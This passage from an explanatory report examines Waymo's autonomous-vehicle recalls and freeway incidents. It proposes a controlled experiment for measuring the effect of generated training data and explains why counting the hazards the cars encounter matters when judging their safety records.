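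The recall report rules out only one explanation, that the car failed to notice the water. Similarly, Waymo attributes the first series of construction-zone incidents to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. The wrong priorities could reflect bad handling, or the policy could have learned them in a simulator that exaggerated the other hazards. To tell these explanations apart, engineers would have to check which scenes the system trained on, compare the world model's predictions with real outcomes, and test the policy in a simulation known to be correct.

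### A comparison that a company could publish

A company could measure the effect of generated training on one specific hazard, such as a closed freeway lane. It would train two versions of the same starting policy, one on generated lane closures and the other on an equal number of ordinary generated scenes, with the same recorded data and number of updates. The second version is necessary because extra or more varied practice explained much of the gain in several of the simulator and robot experiments.

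The company could then test both versions on closures kept out of all training, including the world model's. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo already runs closed-course trials before it expands, and Potter reports that it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. During those drives, both versions could process the same sensor data while the specialist or the existing software controls the car. Engineers would count each version's plans to enter the closed lane as failures, although the test wouldn't show what would have happened next.

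The results would need to include the number of closures the cars encountered as well as the number they entered. In Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, the violations alone don't show whether the cars improved. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software late in 2025, and Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after the update. This is a bad sign, but the period after the update was long and the fleet may have grown. We can't tell whether the violation rate rose or fell without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update.

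The number of encounters also determines how much a clean record means. If the old version entered 2% of the closed lanes it encountered, a new version with the same error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through 150 independent encounters without an error, since $0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$. The encounters would have to be at different closures to count as independent, because the seven cars that drove between cones in the Bay Area on one day may all have made the same mistake for the same reason.
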